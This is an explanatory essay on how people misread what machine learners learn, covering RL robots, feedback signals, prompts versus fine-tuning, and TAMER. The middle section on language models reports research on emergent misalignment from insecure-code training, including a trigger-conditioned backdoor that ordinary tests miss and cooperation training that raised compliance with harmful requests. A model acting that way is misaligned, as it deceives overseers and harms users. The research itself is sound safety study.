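The way the researchers made the videos complicates the comparison. They trained the cleaning robot for 10,000 episodes, saved its policy every 500, and recorded the saved policies in action, so the learning took place between the attempts that people saw. Someone who saw no learning within an attempt was right about that attempt, and someone who thought that knowledge had vanished may have been comparing attempts separated by hundreds of practice runs. People who watched all of the training might judge it differently.

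The participants had description as well as experience, because before watching they read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and an account of each robot's rewards. Only eight of the 1,105 separate statements the researchers found in the responses explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to a robot, although others mentioned trial and error, rewards or practice. Since everyone read the introduction, the study can't show whether it helped.

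### What the observers would have done

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed 204 teaching intentions, which are the answers the same 34 people wrote when asked how they would help the robot in each video to learn better.

People judged the robots by two standards. Some compared a robot's performance with what the task required, noting, for example, that the arm had not even touched the box. Others compared it with the robot's earlier attempts, noting that its aim had improved a lot. Two overseers could therefore watch the same clumsy attempt and disagree about whether to step in.

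Many people wanted to do more than give feedback. Some would have told the robot where the dirt and vases were, but a Q-learner can't use that information. Others would have redesigned it, including one who wrote that "the robot needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", though both robots already did this. Someone who mistakes slow learning for no learning may try to replace a system that only needs more time.

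Some people would have done nothing, but for different reasons. They might think the robot had mastered the task, want it to explore on its own, or have run out of ideas. So an overseer who stops giving feedback isn't necessarily satisfied.

None of the 34 could intervene, so their answers show how they intended to teach, not how well it would have worked. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues observed people teaching systems to label documents or find objects in images, while other people secretly played the part of the system. Nobody told the teachers how the learner worked, but they formed their own ideas about it and sometimes withheld useful knowledge as a result. In *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching*, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2023) studied people without machine learning expertise who used a teaching interface for a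 common classification task. They also treat people's expectations and perceptions of learning as possible influences on how well teaching goes.

### When the update happens

A teacher can also misjudge a machine because they expect it to change at the wrong time. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, argue that people expect a learner to adapt during a lesson, as a human pupil would. Many robots update only later. The paper places robots on a scale according to how closely their updates follow the teaching:

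| Level of coupling | When the robot updates |
|---|---|
| None | Never, whatever the teacher does |
| Singular | Once, after the whole session |
| Iterative | At intervals, such as after each part of a task |
| Step | Continuously |

Some robots combine several levels. One might adjust its grip at every moment but revise its route only at the end of the day.

Suppose a teacher corrects a robot with singular coupling ten times in an afternoon. It makes the same mistake after the tenth correction as before the first, because it will process all ten overnight. The teacher has observed the robot accurately, but can't tell from this whether the corrections will work. A sentence explaining when the robot updates would help the teacher, but watching for longer that afternoon would not.

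Dallas and colleagues applied their scale to 20 papers on human-robot teaching and found that people also make the opposite mistake. In several studies, scripted movements or shifts of gaze made robots that never updated appear to be learning. The teachers responded by exaggerating their demonstrations or changing their timing, though this could not affect the robot. Ho and colleagues' scripted dog had a similar effect on its trainers.

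A false impression can even improve teaching. In another of the reviewed studies, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, so it seemed to be learning in stages, although it updated only once, at the end. People who taught this robot cared more about varying their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still, and their robot performed better.

The evidence for what teachers expect is indirect. Dallas and colleagues inferred from theories of human education that teachers expect immediate change, and recruited no participants. The 20 papers they drew on came from the reference list of a single overview and used different robots and tasks. The examples show that teachers can be wrong about whether a robot is updating, but not how often they are.

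### Four hundred times as long

Early progress is a poor guide to how quickly a machine will learn the rest. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* describes a simple network that had to learn which of five actions was correct in each of five situations. On average, it needed about 400 times as many steps to learn the fifth situation as the first. As the network learned the correct action for one situation, it also became more likely to choose that action in the others, where that action was wrong. As a result, it rarely tried the actions that would have earned rewards there.

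The paper compared this network with a meta-learner already trained on many tasks of the same kind. The meta-learner took only 4.3 times as many steps to learn its fifth situation as its first. If both systems learned their first situation in 100 steps, the ordinary network would take about 40,000 steps to learn its fifth, and the meta-learner would take 430.

An overseer used to meta-learners might therefore give up on an ordinary network during a long but normal pause, while one used to ordinary networks might wait far too long to check on a meta-learner that had stopped learning.

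### Showing the size of the error

Since behaviour can lag behind learning, researchers have tried to make the learning itself visible. *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal based on the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what the learner estimated and what it then found:

error = reward + gamma × value of the next action − old Q

The dog's learning rule is equivalent to adding a fraction of this error to the old estimate:

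new Q = old Q + alpha × error

In Q-learning, "the next action" here means the best one available. The paper's own formula uses the action the learner actually takes next, which gives the same result unless that action is a random move. The signal, called Insight, ignores whether each error is positive or negative and averages the sizes of the last N:

Insight = (|error 1 step ago| + |error 2 steps ago| + … + |error N steps ago|) / N

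The sizes of the errors on the five left turns at the junction are 0.60, 0.48, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.25. If we count only these turns, set N to 5 and assume there were no earlier errors, Insight rises from 0.12 after the first turn to 0.40 after the fifth. An observer would see the signal rise while the robot was still turning left, and could infer that something was changing. Averaging makes the signal easier to notice but also delays it, so Insight is highest after the fifth turn even though the robot learned most from the first.

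The paper tested the signal in a simulation, with no human participants. It used a close copy of the cleaning task, in which a Q-learner on an 8 × 8 grid earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Alpha was 0.1, gamma was 0.95 and N was 5. The results come from five runs of 300 episodes each.

Insight rose sharply during roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect rewards noticeably more often. Once the robot had settled on a route, the signal's peak moved back from the exit towards the start as the values along the route caught up. The signal continued in weakening waves after the robot's success had levelled off. In these runs, at least, the signal revealed learning early and late in training that an observer of the robot's behaviour would have missed.

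### When a large error is not progress

The exception was the vases, which produced by far the largest average signal, even late in training. *Grounding Insight* compares this to trauma but warns against taking the word literally. The learning rule suggests a more ordinary explanation. If nothing of value follows a breakage, the first one produces an error of −1 and lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.1. That may be enough to make the robot avoid the vase. It will then hit the vase again only through a random move, and each breakage shrinks the error by a tenth, so even the eighth would produce an error of about −0.48. The signal stays large because the robot already avoids the vase and rarely gets to learn from breaking it. A large Insight signal at a vase late in training may therefore not change the robot's behaviour at all.

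Random rewards cause a more serious problem, because they can make the average signal the same before and after learning. Suppose an action earns 1 on a random half of occasions and 0 on the rest, and gamma is 0. A learner that starts with an estimate of 0 has an error of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average size of its error is 0.5. Once it has learned the correct value of 0.5, its error is always +0.5 or −0.5, so the average size is still 0.5.

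If the action pays off only 20% of the time, the average size of the error starts at 0.2. When the estimate reaches the correct value of 0.2, it is:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Insight rose as the learner approached the right answer, and it will stay high when there is nothing left to learn. This problem could not appear in the simulation because the rewards were fixed. Human teachers probably add randomness, since they don't always give the same feedback for the same action.

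The signal also leaves out alpha. With alpha at 0, a learner would learn nothing from its errors, keep making them and show high Insight indefinitely. The paper suggests that observers could use the signal to tell whether a robot is stuck, still consolidating what it has learned or malfunctioning, but in this case it would mislead them. Multiplying each error by alpha would show how far the estimate moved. Averaging the signed errors over more than five steps would remove much of the effect of random rewards, though real gains and losses might then cancel out.

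Even a signal that measured every change correctly would not show whether the change was an improvement. A teacher who punishes the right action by mistake can cause a large error and a large update in the wrong direction. *Grounding Insight* suggests that when the signal falls, teachers could stop if the behaviour is what they want and give more instruction if it is still wrong. Combining the signal with the observer's own judgement of success seems sensible, but whether people would read the signal this way is untested.

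### A robot that looks at its best guess

A teacher may learn more from seeing what the machine now predicts than from seeing how large its last error was. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested this idea with a robot that learns to sort objects into bins from demonstrations. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin where it predicts the object will go. It moves faster when it is more confident:

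speed = maximum speed × probability of the predicted bin

The researchers first tried this on simulated teachers, programs that were given the robot's learning rule but not its initial beliefs or which features of the objects it could use. The robot's predictions helped these programs choose better examples only when the robot could learn the task but started with a bias towards the wrong rule. When the robot lacked a feature it needed, no examples could teach it the task, but the predictions still helped the more sophisticated programs detect this, partly because the true explanation was always among the possibilities they included.

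Next, 87 people taught a simulated robot online. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, while those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the robot once without seeing predictions, then once while seeing them.

| What the robot was like | Effect of seeing predictions on how well it learned | Effect on people's estimates of what it had learned |
|---|---|---|
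| Started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin | Better | No reliable improvement |
| Started with no bias | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Could not use shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

When people could see the robot's predictions, they taught the biased robot better but did not become reliably better at judging what it knew. For the robot that couldn't use shape, their judgments of its knowledge of the shape rule became more accurate, but their teaching got worse. They gave this robot more examples, apparently because they kept teaching the shape rule until they realised the robot could not learn it. The extra examples may have confused the robot about the rule it could learn. Practice could have contributed to the improvement with the biased robot, since everyone saw the predictions second, but it would not explain why people taught the other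 robot worse.

Finally, 17 students taught a physical robot that started with the same bias and showed its predictions only by turning its head towards a bin. The researchers deliberately did not explain this, although a written explanation might have prevented some confusion. Nine students realised that the gaze was related to the robot's estimate of the sorting rule, and their robots learned better with the gaze than without it. The other eight gained no reliable benefit. They thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show it had understood. Hardly anyone noticed that the head turned at different speeds. The groups were small, and the nine may have been more attentive teachers anyway.

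The students who saw a nod thought the lesson had succeeded, although the nod signalled a prediction that might have been wrong. In the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, scripted gaze also persuaded teachers that robots were learning when they were not. A teacher could check whether a robot's gaze depends on what it has learned by showing it several objects that follow a new rule, then picking up another and waiting. If it does, the gaze should begin to turn towards the correct bin before the teacher moves the object there.

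## How language models learn from stated rules and from training

Unlike the simulated dog, a language model can learn from a rule in its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) as well as from further training. An overseer who has seen a model follow a written rule may expect training on the same rule to have the same effect.

In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to answer refund requests. Its policy is to refund items that cost £50 or less and refuse the rest. The manager first writes this policy into the prompt, but later removes it and trains the model on 200 past cases instead. In half of them, the shop refunded a small item that cost £50 or less, and in the other half, it refused to refund a large item that cost more. All 200 decisions also fit a different policy, "refund only small items".

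### What changes in the model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer. The probability depends on the text in front of it and on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which researchers usually write as θ:

p(answer | text, θ)

When the manager states the rule in the prompt, the model's input changes but θ does not. The model now calculates the probability of each answer given both the rule and the customer's request. If the manager deletes the rule, its effect disappears. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term that also covers learning from worked examples in the prompt.

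Fine-tuning is further training that changes the parameters. The manager could fine-tune the model on documents that state the rule, such as a staff handbook, or on the 200 cases. The basic step is the same for both:

new θ = old θ + step size × gradient of log p(training text | preceding text, θ)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the probability fastest. Each training step on the handbook makes a sentence such as "we refund items up to 50 pounds" more probable, while each step on the cases makes the shop's decision more probable after a request like that customer's. Neither kind of training adds the rule to the model the way a programmer would add a line of code.

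Reinforcement learning can also use the cases, but it doesn't show the model the right answer. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person or program scores them. In a simple version, each answer then changes the parameters like this:

new θ = old θ + step size × (score − average score) × gradient of log p(answer | request, θ)

Answers that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable.

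### The garden chair and the watch

A toy model with two parameters, far simpler than any language model, shows why the 200 cases may not teach the manager's rule. Let "cheap" be +1 for an item that costs up to £50 and −1 for any other, and let "small" be +1 for a small item and −1 for a large one:

log-odds of a refund = w_price × cheap + w_size × small

Suppose w_price starts at 0 and w_size at 1, because the model is already more likely to refund small items. In the first case, the shop refunded a small item that cost £20. The log-odds are 1, so the model assigns a 73% probability to a refund. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.13, to both parameters, and the probability rises to 78%.

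Price and size agree in every training case, so every update changes the two parameters by the same amount and the difference between them stays at 1. Suppose a customer returns a bulky garden chair that cost £30. Its log-odds are w_price − w_size, which is −1, so the chance of a refund is 27%. It was 27% before training and would still be 27% after 20,000 cases in which price and size agree. The chance for a small but expensive £200 watch stays at 73%. Meanwhile, the model's decisions on items like those in the training data become almost perfect.

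How the model treats the chair and the watch depends on its initial parameters, which training never corrects. A language model has far more than two parameters and may behave differently, but the evidence it learns from has the same gap. The written rule has no such gap because £30 is less than £50.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. In the shop example, suppose the cases also included refunds for £30 chairs. Price alone would then explain every decision, but the £200 watch would still be a new combination of size and price. A learner that uses the simplest rule that fits the cases would refuse the refund, while one that compares the watch with past cases would be undecided, because the watch resembles the refunded items in size and the refused ones in price.

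The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial items with this structure. When the networks had learned the examples in training, they always followed the simple rule. When the examples were in the prompt, the networks were equally likely to give either answer. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, relied partly on the simple rule even when the examples were in its prompt, while one with a billion parameters hardly did so. The researchers did not train the larger models on the examples, so they directly compared learning from training with learning from the prompt only in the small networks.

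They also gave the 70-billion-parameter model examples in which colour and shape explained the answers equally well. The manager's original 200 cases create the same ambiguity. The model tended to go by colour. Nothing in the examples favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from earlier training, and an overseer could not have found it by reading the examples.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

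Stating the rule removes the ambiguity of the cases, but the statement can have a different effect in the prompt than in the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways.

One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training data always put the name before the description. Each test question gave a description and four names to choose from. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose correctly almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. It tended to choose the names of other celebrities, which had sometimes come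 after a description in the training data.

The other datasets used invented words, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew:

- After learning 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to reverse them. The prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but by less.
- In 69 short logic problems, the model had to draw a conclusion from two statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and the prompt did much better.
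- A set of 2,200 documents described 110 linked categories. Here the fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts, perhaps because related facts offered another way to the answer. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, the prompt offered hardly any advantage over fine-tuning.

If the same holds for the shop, a model fine-tuned on a handbook might complete the sentence about the refund limit correctly and still fail to apply the limit to the watch.

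Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to put the documents in the model's prompt, ask it to write out what followed from them, and add the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often worked as well as or better than putting the documents in the prompt. The manager could similarly add statements such as "a £30 chair qualifies for a refund" to the handbook. The main experiments used one model from 2024, and the invented words may have made reasoning from the prompt harder than it would be with ordinary language.

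Fine-tuning has done better in other comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could also perform well on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models invented languages, in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid. The models received up to 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, with no instructions. The researchers tested whether the models gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with mistakes. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the language taught, and the two methods did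 equally well on other languages. Learning from the prompt varied much more between models, and changed with the symbols the language used.

The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks do. Lampinen and colleagues asked questions whose answers followed from a few stated facts, and a model with those facts in its prompt can combine them as it answers. Learning the invented languages meant picking up regularities spread over many strings rather than combining facts, which suits training because training makes many small adjustments. A refund limit is more like a stated fact, while the tone of a shop's messages to customers is more like a regularity. So an overseer can't assume that one method will generalise better for every lesson.

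### A hundred rounds of wins and losses

A prompt can also contain outcomes, which lets researchers test whether models learn from experience as people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options for 100 rounds. Nobody was told the odds, but after each round they all saw what both options had paid. The table shows how often each group chose option B in the two of the four tasks where option A always paid nothing. The models' figures are ranges because the researchers supplied the history in two ways, as an ordinary conversation or as a complete record in every prompt.

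| Option B | Better option on average | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning 1, otherwise lose 10 | A | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% |
| 90% chance of losing 1, otherwise win 10 | B | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% |

Both people and models chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it should, as people usually do in decisions from experience, but they seem to have done so in different ways. Across all four tasks, the models made the choice that would have paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Anyone who always did this in the first gamble would choose B about 90% of the time, because B usually wins. GPT-4o mini in the conversation format fitted another simple rule slightly better, tending to repeat a choice that had just paid and to switch after one that had not.

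People and the models reacted very differently to the rare outcome. In the first gamble, the models avoided B immediately after it lost 10, but this effect had almost disappeared a round later. People were least sensitive to the loss three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again. Unlike any of the models, people also tended to change their choice after any surprise, even one that should have encouraged them to keep it. After choosing A and seeing B lose 10, they switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing B win 1.

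An overseer who saw only the averages might conclude that these models learn from outcomes much as people do, and would then often mispredict what the models did after a loss. Both models date from 2024. Having the complete record in every prompt only partly reduced their reliance on the latest round. Their parameters never changed, so the experiment tested in-context learning and can't show how reinforcement learning on the same outcomes would have changed them.

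*Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, and compared them with 360 people. The models read either the odds of each option or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, then made a single choice. The paper calls any difference in choices between the two formats a description-history gap, because the models read about outcomes they had not caused.

Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff whether they read the odds or a history of outcomes, though Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more between the two than the others did. Conversational models strayed much further from that standard when they read a history. Most open reasoning models also showed a large gap, so training a model to reason does not reliably remove it. People chose the higher average payoff more consistently after reading a history than after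 reading the odds, so the models' gap does not copy the human one. The study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, and its human participants read histories instead of drawing their own samples, so this result doesn't overturn the findings from people who did draw their own.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Besides teaching the shop's model the wrong refund policy, training can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned to write code with security vulnerabilities also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users want, such as deception. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the result as surprising and its mechanism as still poorly understood.

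*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a variation in which the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger. The trained model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an overseer who tested it with ordinary prompts could have missed the problem.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* tests one possible explanation, that this kind of training erodes the model's earlier safety training. If that is mainly what happens, an overseer would expect even harmless examples to do some damage. Another possible explanation is that the examples strengthen a general persona, the sort that would write insecure code without saying so. In that case, the effect should depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them.

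There is some evidence for both. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data designed to teach no particular trait, and the models' traits still shifted. The changes in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move it back toward how it was before its developers trained it as an assistant, which fits with erosion. But these shifts were much smaller than those from training aimed at a trait, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

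Broad effects can be helpful as well as harmful. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on true statements made models more accurate on new questions, and other work in which training on people's preferences or on a style made them more sycophantic. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites evidence that training on particular good traits can improve behaviour generally. It is hard for an overseer to know which of these effects will happen, because a narrow set of examples rarely seems to concern anything beyond its own topic.

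### Telling a model to misbehave while training it

An instruction can change what a model learns from the same examples. Suppose the employee who handled the shop's 200 cases was curt with customers. Fine-tuning a model on those replies would probably make it curt too. With inoculation prompting, the manager adds an instruction such as "be curt with the customer" to every training example, then leaves it out when the model serves customers. The model should then be less curt than if the manager had trained it without the instruction.

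Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. The model already expects to be curt, so the examples exert less pressure on it to become curt in general. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, put this idea into a simple mathematical model, which amounts to:

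change in the trait = k × (level that training rewards − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is how fully the change carries over to prompts without the instruction, with k = 1 meaning completely. Suppose curtness runs from 0 to 100. The untrained model scores 10 normally and 80 when told to be curt, and the 200 replies score 90. With k = 1, ordinary fine-tuning adds 90 − 10 = 80 points, so the model ends at 90. Fine-tuning with the instruction adds only 90 − 80 = 10 points, so the model scores 20 once the manager removes the instruction. The instruction to be curt doesn't help the model decide who gets a refund, so training still has to teach that.

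The method works less well when an instruction also accounts for the behaviour the manager wants to teach. Suppose the manager worries that the model will learn to go by size, and adds "refund only small items" to the training prompts. That instruction gives the right decision in all 200 cases. In the toy model, we can represent it as a temporary addition of 4 to w_size. The first case then has log-odds of 5 and a probability of 99.3%, so the update adds about 0.003 to each parameter instead of 0.13. The model hardly learns to go by either size or price. To teach the price limit, the manager would need cases where size and price lead to different decisions, such as a refused refund for a £200 watch.

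Hunter and colleagues note that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in these studies. But Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, and could not say whether the method would work with reinforcement learning. When they trained models on Spanish text written in capital letters, inoculating against Spanish also changed how much the models learned to use capitals, for unclear reasons. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait but show it only in certain contexts. If so, the manager's model might be polite in ordinary conversations but curt with a customer who happened to write "be curt with me".

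Stating a rule during training can also weaken a lesson the teacher intends. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes training a model to work out rules from example images. When the training prompts showed only the examples, the paper's two reported gains over the untrained model were 17.0 and 22.0 points. When the prompts stated the rule alongside the same examples, the gains fell to 12.1 and 12.3 points. The model had learned to read the rule and relied less on the images. A human teacher would probably think that adding a clear explanation to good examples improves the lesson.

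A model can also learn a description during training instead of reading it in a prompt. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, fine-tuned models on descriptions that implied one kind of behaviour and demonstrations that implied another. Both affected what the models did later, but the descriptions had less influence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a test in which the two agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Axolotl favoured words beginning with vowels, and then on answers written in that way. The model learned the habit more readily than one that had not seen the description. In the shop, a model already trained on the handbook might therefore learn something different from the 200 cases than one that was not, even if the prompt didn't mention the handbook.

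### Forecasts made before training

Training often has surprising effects, so it would help to forecast them from the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could do this. For each question, they named a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and asked how likely the training was to make that failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and measured their failures with multiple-choice questions.

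Leading models were poor forecasters when they had only a description of the task and a sample of the data. The main measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a set of questions where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

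A forecaster that the researchers built for the task scored 0.801. It combined four pieces of information:

- how often that type of failure had emerged in other training runs
- how consistently the data pushed towards that failure
- how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already failed in that way before training

When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same information, it ranked the cases almost as well, scoring 0.785, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.206 and the purpose-built forecaster's was 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so answering "22%" every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172, better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The purpose-built forecaster had learned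 from the results of earlier training runs how much weight to give each piece of information, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only the description, so the forecaster's advantage came partly from experience of outcomes.

A forecast can get the direction of a change right but be far off on its size. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of a dataset from a model's internal response to it, without training the model. In one test, they predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but it appeared 63.4% of the time after training. Methods that looked for keywords or similar meanings in the data predicted 0%.

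None of these forecasters was a person, so the studies provide little direct evidence about human overseers. Hunter and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalise, which suggests that people also find generalisation hard to predict. But researchers are most likely to discuss the results that surprised them, and may have anticipated many others correctly. A better test would be to show people the training data, record their forecasts before training begins, and score every forecast against the results.

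### From a prompt to a training run

An overseer could also try the rule in a prompt first and use the model's response to predict what training would do. Hunter and colleagues tested how well this works for side effects. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and a liking for risk, and tried to strengthen one at a time. They used an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. Each time, another model scored the answers for all 24 traits. The side effect of strengthening trait A on trait B is:

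side effect = score for B after strengthening A − score for B before

The table shows how well different forecasts matched the side effects of fine-tuning. The correlations compare the order of the predicted and actual changes, so 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the side effects of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
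| Giving the same model an instruction to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | up to 0.35 |
| Known correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

Trying the instruction predicted the side effects of training better than asking Claude Opus 5.5 did, and it takes much less compute than training. But it did no better than a forecast that ignored which trait the training was meant to teach and assumed the same side effects every time. Much of what the instruction predicted may therefore be changes that any fine-tuning tends to cause. The comparison is not exact because one of the three models had no instruction condition. The two forecasts may also succeed on different traits.

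Examples in the prompt were even less reliable predictors. In Qwen3.5-9B they hardly predicted the side effects of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.16, although the correlation was 0.67 in the version without assistant training. An instruction predicted the effects of reinforcement learning slightly less well than those of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.52. The largest of the three models had 120 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each combination only once, so the figures may differ for the strongest current models.

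Side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change, but some were serious and hard to predict. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what research on human personality would suggest. A manager who wants a more cooperative assistant would have little reason to check for this unless they had seen it in another model.

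For the refund limit, the manager wants to know whether the model will learn the intended rule at all. If the model refunds the £30 chair and refuses the £200 watch with the rule in its prompt, it can apply the rule to new items. That does not show what it will learn from the 200 cases, because the written rule supplies the information they lack. To find out, the manager can remove the rule after training and test the model on chairs, watches and other items on which the two policies disagree. If it refuses the chair, putting the rule back and getting a refund would show only that the model can still follow the rule when prompted.

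## Building learners that change the way their teachers expect

The people who trained simulated dogs did best with a dog that gave no weight to later rewards, although nobody had told them how it learned. Designers can choose a learning rule with people's teaching habits in mind. They can also limit how much an update changes the behavior an overseer has learned to expect from using a machine.

### Learning to predict the trainer

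Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the machine act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict this feedback for each action in each situation:

new prediction = old prediction + alpha × (feedback − old prediction)

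The machine then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If it stores a separate number for each action in each situation, this is the same as Q-learning with gamma set to 0. Knox and Stone's versions instead calculate the predictions from features of the situation, so feedback on one action also changes the predictions for similar ones.

TAMER ignores future feedback because the trainer has already considered an action's later effects. For example, someone who approves of where a Tetris piece lands has presumably thought about how it affects the rest of the game. An ordinary reinforcement learner may get a reward only at the end and have to work out which of many earlier moves earned it. TAMER also makes no update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may be satisfied or not paying attention. In fast tasks, it spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions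 of the last fraction of a second, because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and 19 trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley. They did not know how it learned. By the third game of Tetris, it cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best programs in the comparison had learned almost nothing by then. But one of those programs reached an average of 3,183 lines after 1,500 games, and another reached 586,103 after 3,000. In the driving task, TAMER beat a standard learner tuned for quick results, but it led one tuned for longer training only for the first five attempts.

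These experiments measured how well the machine performed, so they don't show whether trainers could predict its updates. TAMER also relies on the trainer to look ahead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes TAMER and a later version, VI-TAMER, as variants of one general method. VI-TAMER sets gamma close to 1 and plans for the most feedback over time, so a machine using it can again gain feedback by walking in circles, as the dogs outside the house did.

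### A reward that weakens a habit

Even without foresight, TAMER can react to a reward in a way few trainers would expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it could see only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

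Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a single reward counts as 1, and alpha is 0.5. If the trainer rewards staying once, the prediction for staying falls to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is below the prediction for moving forward. The trainer meant "yes", but TAMER's prediction for staying fell because the reward of 1 was less than the predicted 4.

This could easily happen in practice, because trainers often give smaller rewards as a learner improves. People who trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days also reduced their rewards.

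### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. They tested this with a simulated dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. In its first two lessons, the dog either walked straight through the green tiles, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third lesson, it took the detour in all three cases. If people were only labelling actions as right or wrong, they would have given the same feedback for the first step of that detour, whatever the dog had done before.

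Reinforcement learning has a name for how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour, which is the action's advantage:

advantage = Q of the action − average Q of the actions the learner would take

The average gives more weight to the actions the learner takes more often. Suppose the route through the green tiles is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. For a dog that almost always crosses the green tiles, the detour's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. For a dog that almost always takes the shortest route, the detour's advantage is 6 − 10 = −4. The table compares these figures with the feedback people gave on a scale from −50 to 50.

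| What the dog did in its first two lessons | Advantage of the detour in the example | Average feedback for the detour's first step | Median feedback |
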